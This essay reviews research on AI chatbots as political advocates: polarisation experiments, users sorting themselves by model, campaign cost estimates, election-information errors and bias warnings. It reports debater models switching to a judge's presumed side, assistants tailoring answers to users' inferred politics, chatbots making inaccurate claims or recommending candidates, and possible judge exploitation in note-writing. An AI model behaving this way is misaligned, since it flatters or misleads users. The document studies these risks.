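In most experiments, people's views move closer together, or at least no further apart, after they talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. But in nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose which chatbot each person talked to. The whole audience of a broadcast debate hears both sides, whereas people on their phones can choose which advocate to talk to, and will often choose the one that already agrees with them.

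### Two predictions

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. One study found that it did and the other found that it didn't. Each group thought the study that agreed with them was better, and said afterwards that they had become surer of their original view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. The students judged for themselves how far their minds had changed, which is a weak way to measure it.

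The political scientist John Zaller made a similar prediction about public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people reject a political message when they know enough to see that it conflicts with their own side's views. When two camps argue, the best-informed people in each therefore accept their own camp's message, reject the other's and end up furthest apart.

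Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) argues that information rarely drives people apart. In a series of survey experiments, people from different parties who read the same information usually changed their views in the same direction and by similar, small amounts. Coppock's claim covers evidence and arguments, but not signals about which group favours a policy, which he treats separately. He and Zaller could both be right if arguments move everyone in the same direction until people learn which group is making them.

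The two predictions differ most when people hear both sides. Suppose one citizen thinks there is an 80% chance that the benefits system is biased, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. The tenants' advocate presents an audit whose result is three times as likely if the system is biased, and the agency's advocate presents one whose result is three times as likely if it is fair. If the citizens weigh the audits equally, the two results cancel out and neither citizen's belief changes. But suppose each citizen discounts the audit that goes against their view, treating its result as only 1.5 times as likely if the other side is right. The first citizen's odds that the system is biased double from 4:1 to 8:1, and the second citizen's halve from 1:4 to 1:8. Their beliefs move to 89% and 11%, so the gap grows from 60 percentage points to 78.

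If only the tenants' advocate speaks, both of these biased citizens still move toward its position, to 92% and 27%. An experiment with a single advocate can therefore show that people don't harden their views in response to an unwelcome argument, but it can't rule out biased assimilation.

### Voters who met the other side's chatbot

In experiments of this kind, reported in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign in three national elections and randomly assigned each participant a chatbot for one side or the other. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the chatbots also tried to get their candidate's supporters to vote and the opponent's supporters to stay home.

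Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. According to Science News, the chatbots had little effect on voters who already supported their candidate, perhaps because those voters had little room left to move.

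By rough arithmetic, the two camps would have moved about 5.4 points closer together if everyone had met the other side's chatbot. With random assignment, only half of them do, so the gap closes by about 2.7 points. If nine in ten people had picked their own side's chatbot, it would have closed by about half a point. (This treats the effect of a like-minded chatbot as zero.)

The chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). David Rand, a senior author of the study, told 404 Media that Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, and that people respond less to new arguments the more they have heard before. If so, an AI advocate might have more influence in a local dispute about housing benefit than in a presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that about a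 third of the American effect remained a month later.

In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed with the fact-checks. Rand suspects the models learned this pattern from the internet, where people on the right share more inaccurate information.

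Harris voters who talked to the other side's chatbot therefore heard more false claims than Trump voters who did. The less accurate pro-Trump chatbot also moved opposing voters less, so this difference doesn't show that false claims made the chatbots persuasive. But it does suggest another reason two copies of one model may be unevenly matched in a debate, since one may have less reliable material for the side it has to defend.

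### Steering people to the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a chatbot meant to bring people together. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated how much their government should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep support at its current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). GPT-4o then talked to them for up to six minutes and tried to move them towards 4. It used one set of fact-checked arguments for people below 4 and another for people above it.

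Most people did not change their answer, but enough did to shrink the gap in opinion between liberals and conservatives by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. The effect on how far people were from the midpoint was still detectable a month later. Affective polarisation, the dislike between people who disagree, hardly changed. People liked their opponents no better and thought no better of their morals, though they said they understood them better.

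Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel "validated in their opinions" and leave them more confident. It was in effect a like-minded adviser, and the gap between liberals and conservatives did not grow among the people who talked to it. One short conversation with an agreeable chatbot may therefore do little harm, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a chatbot arguing for a voter's own side had little effect. Neither experiment tested the effect of a year of such conversations.

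In the second experiment, on immigration, some people talked to the chatbot, some talked to a person who held the opposite view and had the same goal as the chatbot, and some just read the arguments. All three groups moved closer to the midpoint on average, although the change among those who talked to a person could be due to chance. Reading the text worked at least as well as talking to the chatbot. Its readers, who moved closer together, came close to hearing two advocates, because the text contained the arguments aimed at both sides.

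That is only weak evidence against biased assimilation. Both sets of arguments were for moderation, whereas rival advocates would have argued for opposite positions. Walter also excluded people who started at the midpoint, and the second experiment had no untreated group. Some of the shift toward the midpoint may therefore be chance, since someone who picks 5 one day may pick 4 the next for no particular reason, and nobody started at 4 who could drift the other way.

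The COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues are a better test. Sceptical and mainstream judges heard both sides, and both groups became more accurate.

A chatbot like Walter's, which steers people towards the midpoint of a scale, would be a poor guide to a question of fact. Suppose citizens rate the benefits system from 1 (badly biased) to 7 (perfectly fair), and the truth is 1. Moving everyone to 4 would bring the city together, but it would make the citizens who started at 1, 2 or 3 less accurate. Walter chose the midpoint as a neutral reference point, recognising that there is no agreement on where people ought to converge. That may be reasonable for a policy, but the number of people who believe a factual claim doesn't affect whether it is true.

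### Arguing against a chatbot

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers told some people to argue for their own view and others to argue against it, so the chatbot defended what the second group already believed.

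When people argued with a chatbot, those who defended their own view ended up less polarised than those who played devil's advocate, contrary to what classroom research had suggested. They had a smaller gap between their feelings towards allies and opponents, and they moved further towards the other side on the issue. Both differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Hearing a good case from the other side seems to have helped more than having to invent one, at least at first.

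Zhu and colleagues also had the chatbot debate to win in some conversations and discuss the issue collaboratively in others. They expected the competitive version to make people defending their own view more hostile, but it reduced hostility about as much as the collaborative one did. This is encouraging for debate between AI advocates, since the two are bound to attack each other's arguments.

Overall, talking to the chatbot reduced hostility no more than writing an essay did. People who defended their own view to the chatbot showed less support for democratic norms afterwards than those who defended it in an essay. Both comparisons are imprecise because so few people wrote essays.

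*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between one advocate and two. In the study, 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot. One version opposed whatever the person said, one supported it, and one gave arguments from both sides. People who talked to the opposing chatbot were the most likely to change their opinion. The balanced chatbot changed opinions less, as one would expect if opposing arguments partly cancel out.

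However, people trusted the opposing chatbot less. Those who had talked to the supportive one used more agreeable language in the discussion that followed, so having their views confirmed did not make them more combative. These results are only suggestive, because each version had fewer than 30 people on average.

### Advocates with a party label

Most of these chatbots had no party affiliation, which may have made them easier to listen to. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. This is close to Zaller's mechanism, in which people resist an argument once they recognise that it comes from the other side. This resistance is a problem for debate, because everyone knows that the agency's advocate works for the agency.

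In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Americans to pick an issue and write down their view on it. Each person then talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with that view. The researchers compared each of the other groups with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion.

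A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the person reduced affective polarisation the most, by 5.3 points, or about 11%. The researchers measured affective polarisation as the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. A chatbot from the person's own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people cooler towards their own party. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed, as people would expect, reduced it by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers counted only the people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

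These conversations changed how people felt about the parties but didn't, on average, change their own opinions. Walter's chatbot, by contrast, changed opinions without making people like their opponents more. Nearly all of the effects had disappeared a month later. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the surprising chatbots reduced hostility or the fully like-minded one increased it.

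In a contest between declared advocates, people mostly hear what they expect. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that citizens would like the other side more if its advocate occasionally admitted that the citizens had a point, but an advocate whose goal is to win has little reason to do this.

### When people choose their adviser

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned participants to an opposing chatbot, a like-minded one or a text. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI and can ignore sources they dislike. The experiments suggest that people would choose the like-minded chatbot. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the validating chatbot more than the one that tried to shift their views, and Kim and colleagues' participants found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying.

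The best evidence on which AI people choose comes from an experiment with 1,884 Americans, reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026). People compared answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use, with a payment for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one. People returned to a model they had previously preferred 71% of the time.

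The sorting was far from complete, since a 20-point gap leaves a lot of overlap. Some of it may reflect differences in how useful people found the answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI responses to political questions, and every model except Grok got more approval on average from liberals than from conservatives. Grok and Claude are general assistants with no assigned side, so people choosing between openly partisan advocates would probably sort themselves more sharply, though nobody seems to have tested this.

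People may be less reluctant to hear the other side from a machine than from a person. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how much more willing people were to talk politics with an AI from the other party than with a human from it, by having them trade off the conversation against an unpleasant task, reflecting on death. But people who would rather talk to an opposing advocate than think about death wouldn't necessarily seek one out in everyday life.

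### Advocates that take the listener's side

Even people who use the same chatbot may get different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who were identical except for their politics, which they revealed in small talk before asking a political question. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to answer most users. It engaged more with conservatives but did not adapt its answers to suit them. The assistants did adapt to users on harmless subjects, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

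*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT inferred people's politics from its stored memory and custom instructions, and adjusted its answers to questions on other topics. Someone who once complained to a chatbot about welfare fraud might therefore get a different account of the benefits system than her neighbour gets, without asking for it.

Unlike those assistants, the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* were trying to win. Carro, Mester and colleagues first recorded which side each of four models leaned towards on 145 questions with no established right answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They then told each model that its goal was to persuade a judge and asked it to choose a side to defend. They always described the judge in a way that suggested he or she would disagree with the model. For example, a model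 that had put duty above revenge got a vindictive judge.

The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their original leaning. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before arguing alone than before facing an opponent, while the two OpenAI models did the opposite.

It isn't clear that switching would have persuaded a real judge with those views. The AI model that judged the debates had instructions to be objective, so it did not play the character in the description. The models were also less persuasive when they switched than when they argued for the positions they had leaned towards at the start.

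In this experiment, the rules gave the remaining side to the opponent, so the two advocates still debated. Elsewhere, two advocates that are free to choose might both take the listener's side. For example, two news apps that want to keep their subscribers might each offer an AI commentator. In the north of the city, where most people think the benefits system is biased, both commentators would say that it is. In the south, where most people think it is fair, both would say it is fair. Most residents would then hear from two AI systems without hearing an argument against what they already thought.

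### Models that learn from their own users

Sorting could also make the chatbots themselves more different. Developers often train models on users' reactions, so a model with mostly Republican users may learn to give answers that Republicans like, which attracts more of them. Törnberg and colleagues call this a centrifugal alignment spiral. To test part of it, they took pairs of identical open models and trained one copy on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican one. The simulated users' preferences came from real opinion surveys.

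The copies answered 160 questions that divide the parties and had not come up in training. They chose different answers 12% of the time for one family of models, 21% for another and 41% for a third. Some of this may be random variation between training runs, but in all five runs for each family, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average.

The researchers then simulated 5,000 users and four models that kept learning from whoever chose them. In some versions but not others, small initial differences grew until the models were distinct and had separate audiences. The outcome depended on how strongly users cared about politics and how readily the models adapted. For this spiral to happen outside a simulation, real users would have to notice such differences and switch models because of them, which no one has yet shown.

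Mixing feedback from all users before training largely prevented the split. In a small test with one model family, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions with separate audiences and 3.8% with fully shared feedback. Törnberg and colleagues note that someone must then decide whose preferences the shared feedback should represent.

Shared feedback also gives the models the same blind spots. If every chatbot in the city learns that users are happy with an answer based on the agency's published refusal rates, people in the north and the south will hear the same answer and may well agree. But if the published rates hide the bias, they will all be wrong, and no rival chatbot will correct them.

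## What if one side has the stronger or more widely heard advocate?

Experimenters usually give both sides of a debate copies of the same model, the same word limit and the same judge. In a public dispute, one side often has a better model, more money to reach people, or a head start. The benefits agency can buy the best advocate and message every claimant in the city, while the tenants' group may have a free chatbot and a mailing list. Reach probably matters most, because it varies far more than skill does.

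### Access to the strongest model

An honest side rated 300 points below its opponent in skill would lose most of the time, by the rough Elo calculation for the story debates, and two products on sale in the same year were about that far apart. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters, warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals with stronger cases. They expect corporations, political campaigns and governments to have the easiest access, and point out that these organisations could use AI to replace professional persuaders as well as assist them.

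The tenants may not need the most expensive model, since a small open one matched a version of GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies. But training a reward model takes thousands of conversations whose effects on listeners are known. The UK AI Security Institute does not let Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models. Unlike a tenants' group, an organisation that talks to a million people a year can collect this kind of data itself.

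### Paying to be heard

Persuaders have to get people's attention before changing their minds, and experiments with paid participants skip that first step. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, by the abstract's count, and then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot.

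In the first experiment, some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition. Others discussed the issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot was no more persuasive, and on one of the two measures the advertisements did slightly better. (The later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, with newer models, did find a lead for chatbots.)

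Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost a campaign to win one extra supporter, by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the chance of persuading them.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
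| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid-survey website | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because of the third column. Both the video and the chatbot had a lasting effect of about five percentage points in the first experiment. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would keep all of this effect in the real world, but that an advertisement would keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 experts. The median estimate was 14%, which would put the cost of an advertisement at about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

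People who choose to talk to a chatbot probably pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, so 14% may be too low for chatbots. But 100% is probably too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, since their paid participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta did. The estimates therefore don't show which method is cheaper.

Of the $3.68 spent on each conversation in the second row, about five cents went on running the model and the rest on advertising. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' generous assumption, 57,000 votes nationwide.

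An advocate's total influence is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. In the British experiments, AI systems moved listeners nearly three times as far as ordinary people did, but reach can easily differ by a factor of 40. Suppose the agency's advocate reaches 80,000 citizens and moves each by 5 points, while the tenants' advocate reaches only 2,000 but moves each by 10. The agency's advocate still has 20 times as much influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise say that exposure to digital content in general varies much more than its persuasiveness.

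The multiplication assumes that people pay equal attention to both advocates. A mass text message is easy to ignore, so the agency's 5 points might really be a quarter of a point, which would give the two sides equal influence.

### What the developer lets a model argue

Even if both sides use the same model, its developer can favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that power would then go to the suppliers of persuasive AI instead of its users. Most people would welcome GPT-5.2's refusal to promote most conspiracy theories, but a developer can use the same control to make a model refuse to criticise a government customer.

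The tenants would notice a refusal and could try another product. They might not notice if the model wrote them a fluent case but left out the best argument. This could happen without anyone intending it, since models argue more persuasively for positions that match their existing leanings. One check is to have the model argue both sides against itself on many similar disputes and see whether one side keeps winning. Consistent wins wouldn't prove bias, because the winning side might be right more often. Open models offer some protection, since users can run and modify them without the developer's permission.

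### Speaking first, or alone

The agency knows when it will announce a new system, so its advocate can start talking to citizens before the tenants have read the announcement. The order of the arguments may not matter much if people eventually hear both. In the debates about short stories, swapping the order of the answers hardly changed people's verdicts. When a chatbot made a case for a conspiracy theory and a second chatbot rebutted it, the rebuttal lowered people's belief by more than the case had raised it, although the researchers had vouched for the rebuttal. A head start is more useful if citizens vote before the reply arrives.

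Being the only advocate a citizen hears is a bigger advantage. In the COVID-19 trials, judges who heard a lone consultant abandoned right answers about twice as often as judges who heard a debate. Suppose the agency's advocate reaches 60% of citizens and the tenants' advocate reaches 10%, and that hearing one doesn't make people more or less likely to hear the other. Then 6% of citizens hear both advocates and 54% hear only the agency's. Even if rebuttal strongly favours the truth, nine in ten of the agency's listeners would hear no rebuttal.

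The tenants could do better by concentrating on people the agency has already contacted, if they can identify them. The city could also require the agency to link to the tenants' reply in every message. This would cost almost nothing, though many people wouldn't open the link.

### Cheap advocacy for small groups

Persuasive AI could also help the weaker side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that if it became cheap and widely available, small charities and grassroots activists could compete better with well-funded rivals. They paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, whereas Chen and colleagues' chatbot cost about five cents per conversation to run. A tenants' group that could never hire canvassers can afford a chatbot that answers questions at any hour.

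The agency gets the same discount, and both sides still have to pay for attention. But the tenants gain more from their first advocate than the agency gains from another thousand messages, because citizens who had heard only one side can now hear a reply. Small groups may also benefit from trust, since AI is more persuasive than strangers but may not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows. A neighbour could check an argument with the tenants' chatbot and then pass the argument on for free.

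Cheap advocacy therefore seems most useful to groups that already have an audience, such as a tenants' union with members in every building, and much less useful to groups nobody has heard of.

### The 2026 US midterms

Some campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a July 2026 NPR story about political text messages and the company Convos's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, as well as reports that covert influence operations use AI in the same way. It is not clear how many votes this changed in the November 2026 midterms. The early verdict was that AI didn't decide many, according to Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) in *Inside AI's election news diet*.

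Most of the evidence from the midterms concerns ordinary chatbots that voters consulted for themselves. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. But relatively few planned to use them for politics. In a poll described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 said they would seek information from chatbots, and 69% said they would rely on social media.

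Chatbots sometimes told people how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Claude advising a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a member of the Los Angeles City Council. McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), appeared the day before the election. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that NPR tested five chatbots and that four, when pushed, listed candidates to vote for.

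NPR also reported on a study by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner (2026) says in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Of the October answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

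Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so two voters who ask different chatbots the same question may not get equally accurate answers. Most voters cannot tell which chatbot is more accurate.

Other tests gave different error rates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, according to the company Forum AI, four chatbots made factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that the fair comparison is with search engines, which were never perfectly neutral either. MIT researchers studying chatbots' answers to voters told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*,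 that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

#### Getting into the chatbot's sources

A campaign can also influence voters through a chatbot it doesn't control by publishing web pages for the chatbot to find. In September 2026, two news researchers wrote in Politico magazine that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them. They were describing an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

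NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it benefits from concern about unlabelled sources. A partisan site can report a correct election date, so citing one doesn't prove that an answer was slanted. But Miyazaki and Thompson explain that these sites could have influence because a model's training ends well before polling day, so the model has to get current information about a race from web pages it finds and selects.

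One-sided sources could matter even more in a local dispute than in a presidential election. Thousands of articles are written about a presidential candidate, but there might be only four about a local benefits system. If the agency that runs the system wrote three of them, a neutral chatbot could repeat the agency's case to everyone who asks, and nobody would recognise the chatbot as the agency's advocate.

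### AI fact-checkers on X

On the social network X, users can ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim made in an argument is true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite several studies of this practice, including one on the 2025 Portuguese elections. Because people on both sides see the same public reply, Grok could act as a shared referee. But its developer would still decide how it behaves, and the loser of an argument can post a contradictory answer from a different chatbot. Readers then see two verdicts with no rebuttal of either, and can believe whichever they prefer.

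X also lets AI systems write Community Notes, which are short corrections attached to posts. A note appears only if users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This rule makes it harder for the side with more money to win by submitting more notes, because each note still needs approval from both sides. But people on both sides can share a false belief. Training an AI to earn good ratings might also produce notes that please both groups whether or not they are accurate, which would be another form of judge exploitation.

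### Warnings and labels

Telling people that they are hearing from an AI does little to protect them. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was an AI or claimed to be a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2026) in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An AI label did not make Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot less persuasive either, although revealing its instructions cut its effect by about half.

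People do resist when they think a chatbot is on the other side politically. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the view most academic economists hold and not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party.

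| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| Warning about the other party | 0.93 |
| Stronger warning about the other party | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also cut the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. A fourth group read a general notice that AI systems can be biased, which had no detectable effect. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more.

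Democrats read a warning that ChatGPT leaned right, and Republicans read one that it leaned left. Both groups resisted the same chatbot, with no statistically significant difference between them. A warning can therefore make people resist an advocate without helping them judge whether it is correct. The warnings also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their views again.

#### Disapproval without refusal

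For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue they cared about. Participants then read a description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them. The description said whether a person or a chatbot would contact them and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

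People rated openly persuasive outreach as less acceptable than informational outreach, by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.57 in the UK. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom. Using a chatbot instead of a person lowered acceptability by 0.58 and 0.55 points and worsened people's opinion of the organisation behind it. But it made no detectable difference to their willingness to take part, which was already fairly low. People were reacting to a description, so they might behave differently when a chatbot contacts them.

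If they don't, disapproval will do little to limit a powerful advocate's reach, and it may do more damage to groups that depend on their reputation. In the UK, using AI hurt people's opinion of an organisation more when the outreach was informational than when it was openly persuasive. A tenants' group that used a chatbot to explain the refusal figures could lose goodwill it needs, while the agency might have little to lose.

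#### Do warnings protect the truth?

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that a warning can make an advocate with expert opinion on its side less persuasive. No chatbot in the experiment argued for a false position, so the results can't show whether the warning would weaken a false case more, less or equally.

Suppose the true case would move citizens by 12 points and the false case by 9. If warnings cut both effects by 28%, they fall to 8.6 and 6.5 points, and the true case's lead shrinks from 3 points to about 2. If citizens see a warning only about the advocate with the true case, the true case moves them by 8.6 points and the false case still moves them by 9, so the false case has the larger effect.

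The side with more money can pay to spread such a warning. The agency could tell voters of one party that the tenants' chatbot comes from the other, without answering any of the chatbot's arguments. A warning about a specific false claim would be fairer to an honest advocate, but someone both sides trust would have to check the claim first.
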